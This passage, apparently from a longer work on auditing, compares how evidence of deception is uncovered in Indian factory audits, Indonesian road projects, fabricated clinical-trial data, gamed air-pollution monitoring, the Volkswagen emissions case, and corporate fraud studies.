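Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors, who are not paid by the plants. The same researchers ran a second experiment alongside the audits to test whether more of these inspections would reduce pollution. According to J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, each plant in the treatment group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. An engineer and a scientist made each visit. The researchers required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random within the group, so it could not choose which plants received them.

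*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspection only slightly increased compliance. An earlier version of the study (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to receive a citation for breaking pollution standards, but Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, so the number of citations was a misleading measure of the programme's success.

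The proposed explanation is that inspectors ordinarily know something about where to look. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Suppose that five plants in a group of 100 are extreme polluters and the regulator can make 100 inspections. If it spreads them evenly, the extreme polluters receive five, compared with 50 if it correctly suspects those plants and inspects each ten times.

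Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes from a simulation using a model fitted to the experimental data, so it is less secure than the finding that the extra visits accomplished little. The regulator also had poor information, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

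Randomly assigning auditors to plants therefore helped, but randomly choosing which plants to inspect wasted effort because inspectors couldn't act on what the regulator already suspected. Discretion over which plants to inspect does create an opportunity for corruption, since a plant could pay an inspector to stay away. But in Gujarat, according to the simulation, the regulator's knowledge of where to look was worth more than covering plants evenly by lottery.

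### Measuring theft from a road

In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken compared official audits with monitoring by ordinary villagers. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) covers 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave each village a grant, typically about $8,800, and an elected village committee bought the materials and hired the workers. Committee members could steal by billing for materials that never arrived or for wages they never paid.

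Olken needed to know what each road had actually cost. After construction, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places in the road and measured the sand, rock and gravel in them. They used these samples and the road's length and width to estimate the total quantity of each material. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about local prices and asked workers about their pay. Some material disappears even when nobody steals any, such as when sand blows off a truck. Olken's team therefore built four 60-metre test roads from measured quantities of material, then dug them up to see how much the method would miss.

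Missing expenditure, the difference between the village's accounts and this estimate, averaged about 24 per cent. That figure depends on how well the test roads captured ordinary losses, but an error there would affect all the villages in much the same way, so comparisons between groups of villages are more reliable than the figure itself.

Officials in 283 villages learned before construction that the government's audit agency would certainly audit the project, compared with a chance of about 4 per cent elsewhere. The auditors would also read their findings at an open village meeting, so an official caught stealing risked public disgrace even though criminal prosecution was rare.

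Olken separately tried to get more villagers to the meetings where the committee had to account for its spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally issues the invitations, so he can fill the room with supporters. In about a third of the villages, Olken's team had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, which villagers returned to a sealed box. Project staff read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

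| Change in missing expenditure on the road (percentage points) | Total | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

The threat of an audit reduced total missing expenditure from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. Most of Olken's other estimates are close to this, but one gives a fall of only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. That estimate effectively drops 13 of the 50 groups within which he randomised the audits. In the table, only the audits' effect on the total and the invitations' effect on labour come close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

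Invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of some 40 per cent, and halved the missing wages. They barely affected the total amount missing, because materials cost much more than labour. Olken's explanation is that workers at the meetings had a personal reason to demand their own pay, while a thin layer of rock harms everyone in the village a little, so each villager can leave it to someone else to complain.

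The villagers also had trouble seeing the main form of theft. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken 2009) found that a 10 per cent increase in missing expenditure raised the chance that a villager suspected any corruption by only 0.8 per cent. Villagers could recognise inflated prices but not inflated quantities, which accounted for nearly all the missing money. Officials may well have inflated quantities because villagers could not detect it, in which case inviting more villagers would not have exposed the theft.

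Independence mattered even for the comment forms. In some villages, schools sent the forms home with children. In others, the heads of neighbourhood associations, who had ties to the village government, handed them out. Missing expenditure was 5 to 9 points lower where schools distributed the forms, depending on the method of estimation, although not every estimate was statistically significant. Forms distributed by neighbourhood heads had no measurable effect and came back with more favourable comments, apparently because the heads had given them to people likely to approve of the project. The forms were equally anonymous in both cases, but anonymity helped little when the officials' allies could choose who received them.

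### Deterrence and detection

The 8.5-point fall in Indonesia mostly measures how officials behaved when they expected an audit. Olken's engineers finished their survey before the main round of audits began. Auditors had already visited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but missing expenditure fell no further there than in other villages that expected an audit. The threat appears to have caused most of the fall, and it would have done so even if the auditors had later found nothing, provided that officials expected them to be competent.

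The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly failures of procedure and seldom theft. Half the villages had kept the daily expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for obtaining bids. Olken writes that few cases, if any, produced enough evidence for a prosecution, although about a fifth of the money was still missing in these villages. Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors did have less missing expenditure, but the auditors' scores for physical construction showed no clear relationship with it. The auditors worked for the central government and could examine both the accounts and the road, yet they found only grounds for suspicion, and the estimate of the loss came from the holes the engineers dug.

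Some officials also seem to have shifted their corruption to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in villages expecting an audit than in other villages. The evidence leans towards favouritism, though Olken also considers the possibility that honest officials hired relatives because they trusted them. Well-connected villagers who were not relatives saw no comparable increase, and officials' relatives were more likely to hold the better-paid jobs. The core samples could not reveal this kind of corruption, so the measured fall in missing expenditure may overstate the overall fall in corruption.

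The Indonesian comparison does not isolate independence or access, because state auditors differed from villagers in skill, legal authority and the consequences of their findings, as well as in their distance from the village head. The Gujarat experiment comes closer to isolating independence, because auditors under both systems could enter the plants and take the same samples. It also measured detection directly, by repeating the auditors' readings. But pollution is comparatively easy to find once someone takes a sample and sends it to a laboratory, so the reform could improve detection mostly by getting auditors to do the work and report the result. The same reform would probably achieve less where even a diligent and honest auditor can miss the violation, as the state auditors did on Java.

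Neither experiment varied auditors' access while holding their independence fixed. To measure the effect of access, researchers would have to assign equally independent auditors to comparable plants and let only half of the auditors see, for instance, internal records of when the pollution controls were running.

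## What raw records reveal and what outside measurements reveal

A medical journal came close to running that experiment when it began asking authors for their raw data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised controlled trials, in which researchers allocate patients to treatments by chance, submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, who helped to edit the journal, screened them for false data. For 373 trials he had only the manuscript and its supporting documents, and he found false data in 6 (2 per cent). For the other 153 he also had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, and he found false data in 67 (44 per cent). The comparison is mostly about access because he was equally independent of the authors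 in both groups, although he did not choose the 153 at random.

### What Carlisle checked

A manuscript typically gives averages for about five things measured before treatment, such as age and weight. Because patients are assigned to groups at random, the groups' averages should differ by a predictable amount. Carlisle calculated how probable the reported differences were and combined the results into one probability for each trial. He also looked for copied text and figures, implausible results and wrong arithmetic. One manuscript reported 32 counts of patients, and all 32 were even numbers. If odd and even counts are equally likely and independent, that happens by chance about once in four billion trials. Another reported 23 statistical results, and 21 were wrong.

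The typical spreadsheet had 89 rows and 49 columns, so Carlisle had thousands of values to check. He coloured the cells by value to make repetition stand out, plotted each column in the order supplied, and searched for recurring sequences. He counted how often each final digit appeared, since people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. He also recalculated the averages and compared them with those in the manuscript.

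One trial shows what access to the raw data added, because Carlisle examined it first without the data and then with it. He had edited the paper through five revisions without suspecting anything, and the journal published it in March 2019. That same month the journal asked for the spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he could see that someone had copied whole segments. The analysis took him more than 24 hours.

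With a threshold of 1 in 100, the statistical test on the averages would have flagged only 12 of the 73 trials in which he eventually found false data, and about as many in which he found none. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the same test to 568 published trials from all of medicine, with a looser threshold that should flag 10 per cent by chance. It flagged 26 per cent, or 21 per cent after allowing for authors who had confused two common measures of spread. If the measurements within each trial were strongly correlated, as weight and blood pressure might be, the excess disappeared. An outsider with only the averages therefore has reason to ask questions but can seldom tell fraud from a typing error.

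### How much of the gap comes from selection

Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, for instance because its authors had submitted false data before. Half of the 16 he obtained this way contained false data. The journal then began to ask routinely for data from seven countries that submitted many trials: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for data from every trial it had provisionally accepted, according to Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*. Ioannidis (2020) calls the 153 trials a biased sample in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial published alongside Carlisle's paper.

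A fairer test compares all the trials submitted before the policy change with all those submitted after, whether or not they came with a spreadsheet. The overall detection rate rose from 4 to 29 per cent as the share of trials with spreadsheets rose from 5 to 65 per cent. It would have stayed about the same if Carlisle had merely been requesting data from trials he would have caught anyway.

| Where the trial took place | False data found before March 2019 | False data found afterwards |
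|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 | 23 of 49 |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 | 5 of 26 |
| India | 1 of 27 | 7 of 17 |
| Japan | 0 of 19 | 2 of 16 |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 | 7 of 7 |
| All countries | 12 of 314 | 61 of 212 |

The rate rose in each of these countries, so a change in where submissions came from cannot explain the increase. (Carlisle's breakdown by country differs from his totals by about one trial.) He also doesn't seem to have just become more suspicious, because he still found false data in only 2 of the 75 later trials that came without a spreadsheet.

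These figures also allow a rough estimate of Carlisle's detection rate under the old policy. If 29 per cent of the earlier trials had false data too, about 90 of the 314 did, and he found 12 of them, or 13 per cent. This assumes that authors were equally honest and careful in both periods, and that all 61 later findings were correct. Selection also inflates the headline comparison. Carlisle found false data 27 times as often in trials with spreadsheets as in those without, but routine requests raised his overall rate only about sevenfold. Part of that difference arises because a third of the later trials still came without a spreadsheet.

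The choice of countries matters more for the worst cases. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its data were so false that a journal would have had to retract it. After the change in policy, he found false data in 48 of 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries and in about 12 of 28 from everywhere else, nearly the same proportion. But 34 of the 108 were zombies, and only one of the 28 was. The second group is small, and most of its trials had probably already impressed the journal's reviewers. Even so, false data do not seem to have been limited to the countries Carlisle singled out, although zombies may have been much more common there.

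### One man's judgement

Carlisle made all these judgements himself, and he knew who had written each paper and where. He says this is the most important problem with his study. He was more willing to call a trial a zombie if its authors had submitted one before, and he wonders whether his expectations about China and Egypt led him to find more zombie trials there. Ioannidis notes that nobody measured how often a second examiner would have agreed with him.

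His category of false data is also broad, because it includes incorrect calculations as well as fabrication. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors took to be minor, unintentional errors. The gap is also large for the narrower category of zombies, which included 40 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets and 3 of the 373 without.

Carlisle also missed some false data at first, finding it only when he opened a spreadsheet for the second or third time. In one case he did not notice repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision of the paper, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. A stricter examiner might have rejected some of his findings, but rejecting half of the later ones would still leave a rate of 14 per cent, more than three times the earlier one. His exact percentages are therefore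 uncertain, but the spreadsheets almost certainly helped him a great deal.

### Which problems need patient data, and who supplies it

Bramley and colleagues looked again at 209 of the later trials to see how the journal had caught the bad ones. All 35 trials that Carlisle considered fatally flawed had come with a spreadsheet of patient data. In 14 of them, the only recorded problem was false entries in the spreadsheet. Bramley's team could identify only two trials in which anyone had found false results without a spreadsheet.

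This is weaker confirmation than it looks, since Bramley and colleagues adopted Carlisle's classifications without checking them, and an examiner cannot find false entries in a spreadsheet he does not have. More usefully, they found that little else distinguished the flawed trials from the rest. Researchers had registered 94 per cent of the flawed trials in advance, compared with 93 per cent of the others. A standard checklist for bias rated the fatally flawed trials as high-risk slightly less often than trials with milder problems. Every flawed trial took place at a single hospital or clinic, but so did 97 per cent of the rest. An evaluator who received only the registration documents and the finished paper would have had almost no way to tell which trials were flawed.

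Outsiders sometimes catch fraud from published papers alone. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues, 2024) describes an inquiry that began after a review found the same tables in two trials that shared only one author. Comparing tables across papers can catch people who reuse their own or other people's numbers, but not someone who invents a new set for each paper.

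Authors usually hand over their data when a journal asks. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) tracked requests for patient data from 68 trials under review at *Anaesthesia* between June 2023 and February 2024. Authors sent the data for 59 of the trials (87 per cent), though most of them had not mentioned making it available in their manuscripts. Bramley points out that a journal has an advantage over researchers who request data, because authors want it to publish their work. One group refused to send data unless the journal first accepted the paper, and another withdrew its submission after the request.

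The request itself prompted researchers in six trials (9 per cent) to report their own mistakes, once they knew that somebody might check. This resembles the deterrence that Olken saw in Indonesian villages awaiting an audit, although the researchers were correcting errors they had already made.

A journal that asks for everyone's data will still miss a careful forger. Ioannidis writes that Carlisle caught "the uneducated sloppiness", such as large blocks of copied and pasted cells. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* points out that fabricated patient data can also be statistically plausible. Authors supply the spreadsheet themselves and may have altered it many times before the journal receives it. An editor cannot tell from it whether the researchers allocated patients at random, or whether the patients existed. Somebody would have to check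 the data against a source outside the authors' control, as the second team did at the factories in Gujarat.

### Official air readings in China and the United States

Local governments in China used to help collect and report the pollution readings on which others judged them. During the country's "war on pollution", the central government replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors, city by city. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the readings just before and just after each switch. Automating the monitors would not change the air, so a sudden jump in the readings would point to a change in reporting. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across) immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

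If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had been about 26 per cent too low. New equipment can give different readings without anyone having cheated, so the jump alone does not prove that falsification accounts for the whole gap. Greenstone and colleagues describe the earlier information as biased and imperfect. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that the public learned something from the new readings.

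Local governments still had an incentive to look clean after monitoring was automated. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite and other remote measurements to study pollution around the new monitors, and found that local governments concentrated their efforts close to them. As a result, pollution next to the automatic monitors was 3.2 per cent lower. The readings could now be accurate and still make the city's air look cleaner than it was.

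US officials have found a similar opportunity in the published monitoring schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles only one day in six, because someone has to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. The agency estimates that a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it operates every day. It publishes the dates a year in advance. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal money for roads, so they have a reason to keep the air clean on monitored days.

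Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to check the other five days of the cycle. The satellite passes over the United States at about 10.30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. It is a poor substitute for a monitor on the ground, since each reading covers a square 10 kilometres wide and the whole column of air above it. But no county can influence its schedule, and its errors should be much the same on every day of the cycle. Zou found that, from 2001 to 2013, the air across 1,193 sites had 1.6 per cent more particles on days when the monitors were off. The difference is about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

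Several further checks support the explanation that people were responding to the schedule:

- Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day.
- He found none at monitors for other hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to meet.
- At 490 sites that closed, the gap had been about 2.1 per cent, and it vanished once the monitor was gone. Pollution rose on what used to be the monitored days and hardly changed on the others.

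The average gap of 1.6 per cent is small. If ground-level pollution followed the satellite measure, it would make the official averages only about 1.3 per cent too low. But the gap varied widely. It exceeded 7 per cent where a county's reading for the previous month had been above the level of the annual standard, and disappeared where the air had recently been clean. The official figures were therefore most distorted where a county was most likely to break the rules, which is where the regulator most needs them to be accurate.

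Zou could not observe factories changing their output, but he had records of public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Local agencies decide when to issue them. Among 6,232 warnings in 346 areas, he found that agencies were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which he estimates affected around 100 warnings. These agencies were supposed to help enforce the standard, but they could suffer if their area failed it.

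Measuring one day in three reduced the gap to less than 0.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. A secret random schedule might also work, but Zou doubts it would be practical, because the local agencies have to know the dates to do the fieldwork and might share them. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines a cruder method, in which agencies shut monitors down at convenient times.

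An auditor with full access to the US monitors' records would probably have found nothing wrong with them, because the filters were genuine and the laboratories had weighed what was on them. The deception, if it can be called that, took place on days for which no record existed.

### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official tests in the same way that a fairwashing platform deceives its auditor. Before a manufacturer can sell a model in the United States, the EPA has to certify that it meets the emission limits. The standard test takes place in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only while it lasted. The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, so more data from the same test would not have exposed the deception.

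The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test how diesel cars performed in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that they fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, they drove set routes around California's main population centres and took one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. They also tested two of the cars in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator.

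West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that two Volkswagens broke the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount, and the other 5 to 20 times. A third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the portable equipment or to argue that no diesel could comply outside a laboratory.

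The engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can rent a car and measure its emissions. Few companies' products are so easy to examine from outside. The engineers also did not need much money. According to a later presentation by West Virginia University (2019), the award was about $69,000, roughly a third of what the university had proposed, and "serendipity played a major role".

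But the road tests did not explain the excess emissions. Volkswagen told the regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were responsible, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software repair. CARB tested repaired cars the following spring and found their emissions still too high. The regulators then forced an answer by refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could account for the results, and in September 2015 it admitted to the software. CARB's announcement of the violations, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credits the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that led the agencies to investigate.

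About 16 months passed between the engineers' report and the admission. An inspector who could read the engine software and knew what to look for might have found the cause much sooner. The agencies had authority all along to demand information from Volkswagen, but until the road tests they had little reason to suspect that its cars behaved differently outside the laboratory. Within a week of notifying Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen for such software in future, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

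### Facebook's missing users

Researchers who study social media can measure less for themselves, because the companies hold nearly all the records. Facebook gave approved academics a dataset on how its users interacted with posts and links, and many of them used it to study misinformation. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had just published, and found that the figures did not match. The *New York Times* reported that September that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company could not determine. Facebook blamed a technical error.

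A check like Carlisle's would not have exposed this, because the records that remained could all have been genuine. Yet the omission could badly distort a result. If the politically engaged half of users saw ten false stories a month and the other half saw two, a researcher with the incomplete data would report an average of ten, when the true figure is six.

Giglietto's comparison was less independent than a road test because Facebook had produced both sets of figures. If Facebook had compiled the public report from the same incomplete data, the two sets would have agreed. The mismatch showed only that at least one set was wrong, and researchers then relied on Facebook to say which one and why.

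This dependence remains even when outside researchers collaborate more closely with a company. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics who took no money from it and had the final say over their papers' conclusions. But Meta's staff handled the users' raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other projects should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

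Wagner's main concern was that the academics could not ask about things they did not know existed. Meta's staff understood the company's systems and data far better, and had no clear incentive to volunteer everything they knew. The academics were free to publish and had unusually good access, but they had limited ability to tell whether that access was complete. In DeAngelo's terms, their agreement with Meta protected their chances of disclosing a finding better than their chances of making one.

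### Matching the check to the deception

Evidence from both kinds of study suggests that raw records are best at exposing inconsistencies within the data an evaluator receives, while outside measurement can expose data that are entirely false or incomplete. If a researcher copies 50 patients' rows to enlarge a trial, anyone who sees the spreadsheet might notice the duplicates. But if the researcher deletes the 20 patients who did worst, the remaining rows are all genuine, and an evaluator would need a patient list from the hospital to notice that anyone was missing.

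Evaluators can take their own measurements only if what they need to measure still exists or can be repeated, as when engineers test another car of the same model. A patient's blood pressure during an operation two years ago can't be measured again. Repeating the whole clinical trial would be slow and expensive, and a different result would not by itself show wrongdoing, because honest trials of the same treatment often differ by chance. For past events that left no trace outside the organisation, an evaluator may have to rely on the internal records, even if they are imperfect.

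Records are also better for establishing who did what. Carlisle could point to the copied rows and ask the authors to explain them. Zou could show that the air was dirtier on unmonitored days but could not name a factory that had cut its output for the monitor. In the Volkswagen case, the outside measurement came first and gave regulators a specific question to put to the company. This uses access more efficiently than a general search through the company's files.

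Somebody must then be able to act on the answer. The US regulators could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market, whereas *Anaesthesia* struggled even to persuade universities to investigate the trials that Carlisle doubted. Its confidentiality rules also prevented it from warning other journals about a paper before publication. By the time Carlisle wrote up his results, 24 of the trials in which he had found false data had appeared in print, most of them in other journals. He had judged 15 of the 24 to be fatally flawed.

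## Who uncovered corporate frauds and secret nuclear programmes

The exposure of a single fraud like Volkswagen's may owe much to luck. To find out who usually exposes corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who first revealed each of 216 cases at large US companies (*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, 2009).

Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so the list probably omits few important frauds at large companies, but it includes many weak claims. They kept the 501 suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that judges dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million or that concerned misconduct by others, such as underwriters. They also dropped 14 in which the company could not have known that its optimistic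 forecasts were wrong. None of the remaining cases reached a verdict, and companies that settled almost never admitted wrongdoing, so these are, strictly speaking, alleged frauds.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles and credited whoever started the events that exposed the fraud. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although many people think of an employee, Sherron Watkins, as the whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, rarely reveal themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against the company had risen far above normal before the news broke. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22, which may be too high because some may only have heard rumours that others started.

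The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees revealed the other 152. The last column of the table gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
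| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the US securities regulator, have a legal duty to protect investors from false accounts, but together they revealed only about one in six of these frauds.

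### Access, pay and the decision to speak

Dyck and colleagues tested whether access to information explains who reveals fraud. Employees and auditors were the only groups that mostly relied on inside information. After allowing for differences in incentives, they estimated that lacking access to such information made a group about 15 percentage points less likely to reveal a given fraud. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they gave larger frauds more weight. They suggest that the effort of digging for information discourages outsiders only when the fraud is small.

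Auditors have good access but also a financial reason to keep quiet. Half of the 16 auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors when somebody else exposed the client's fraud, and 5 per cent of auditors of large companies generally. The client nearly always initiated the change. The dismissals were not necessarily punishment, since an auditor who has accused the managers of fraud may find it hard to go on working with them. But the auditor loses the fee either way, and the researchers found no significant evidence that exposing a fraud attracts new clients.

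Employees often fared worse. Of those whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities cut. Some could expect a reward, however, because the US False Claims Act allows a person who reports fraud against the government to receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere. A smaller share of lawsuits were weak in healthcare than in other industries, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged false alarms. These rewards serve the same purpose as the reward for honest reporting in the collusion models.

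Auditors uncovered 6 per cent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and 24 per cent after it. The act gave independent directors, instead of managers, the power to hire and dismiss auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, and required closer checks of internal controls. Other reforms and scandals came at about the same time, so the data cannot isolate the effect of greater independence. The act also protected whistleblowers, but employees' share of the cases fell from 18 to 13 per cent. This does not prove that the protection failed, because a rise in auditors' share must lower someone else's.

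### Tips, and the frauds that never appear

Tips are much more prominent in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' analysis of 2,402 cases that its examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of these frauds, internal audits 15 per cent, management reviews 13 per cent and external audits about 2 per cent. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

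ACFE mainly studies people who steal from their own employer, so the organisation is usually the victim and wants the theft discovered. Dyck and colleagues studied companies that had allegedly misled their own investors. The median loss in the ACFE cases was $104,000, which may be too little to affect the accounts of a large company, and only 6 per cent of the cases involved false financial statements. An external auditor could therefore miss many of these thefts and still do the job properly. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of more than $300,000.

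A tip can give an investigator access that the wrongdoer would refuse. Someone who forges invoices will not show an auditor the originals, but a colleague or a supplier might. ACFE reports that organisations with a hotline for tips had a median loss from fraud of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one. These organisations may also be better run in other ways, so the hotline may not account for the difference.

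Both studies begin with frauds that somebody found, so neither set of shares is a detection rate. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data also leave out frauds stopped before the public heard of them and frauds that managers never attempted for fear of the auditor. Suppose that, without audits, managers would commit 100 frauds. The prospect of an audit deters 50, and auditors quietly make managers correct another 30 before the accounts are published. Of the remaining 20, journalists and employees expose seven and auditors expose one. Auditors would get credit for one of the eight revealed frauds, although they had kept 80 out of the published accounts.

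### Arthur Andersen's former clients

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds remain hidden (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2023). In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short sellers searched them for the next scandal. The new auditors had good reason to expose any existing fraud, because they might share the blame if they left it in the accounts.

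The study covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. It counts frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse when these frauds began, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and if the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then:

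share normally detected = rate of revealed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of revealed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 12 per cent of the former Andersen clients and 4 per cent of the other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third. The next table applies the formula to four measures of misconduct, using case counts calculated from the paper's totals and ratios.

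| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because they cover the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is most likely to find. Combining them gives a best estimate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. On this estimate, about 10 per cent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. However, 168 of the 189 cases used for the 33 per cent estimate are corrected accounts, which need not involve fraud.

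Either assumption could be wrong, and the errors would bias the result in opposite directions. If the scrutiny in the example above exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true rate of fraud would be 15 per cent and the normal detection rate would be 27 per cent. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound. But if the scrutiny exposed every fraud, and fraud was one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies, the other companies' fraud rate would be 8 per cent and the normal detection rate would be 50 per cent.

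The researchers checked whether Andersen's clients had committed more fraud than other companies. Before Andersen collapsed, its clients were no more likely to have been caught, and statistical warning signs were no more common in their accounts. From 2004 to 2006, the two groups had similar rates of revealed misconduct, so Andersen's clients were probably not in businesses more prone to fraud. Andersen could still have been a lax auditor, because laxness could have kept earlier frauds hidden and would have stopped mattering once new auditors took over. The similar frequency of warning signs is better evidence against that possibility, though a skilled fraud might not produce any.

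The study also helps show whether auditors miss fraud because they lack access. The new auditors had much the same right to see their clients' records as Andersen had, but less reason to protect earlier accounts. Auditors exposed fraud at former Andersen clients at more than three times the rate at other companies. The comparison depends on 21 cases, and greater attention from the press and investors may have helped the auditors, but lack of access can hardly explain the difference.

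Auditors revealed 16 of the 216 frauds in the first study, or 7 per cent. If only a third of all frauds come to light, the two papers together suggest that auditors publicly expose roughly two or three in every hundred. The estimate leaves out what auditors prevent or quietly correct, and it mostly describes the years before the 2002 reforms.

### Madoff's missing trades

The SEC had no client to lose, but it still failed to catch Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who claimed to trade shares and options for his investors. He made no such trades and paid withdrawals with other investors' money, a fraud known as a Ponzi scheme. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed a total of about $65 billion. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, completed in August 2009, found no evidence that improper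 connections had influenced the staff who examined him. The SEC had the legal power to demand his records, but its three examinations and two investigations never established whether he was trading at all.

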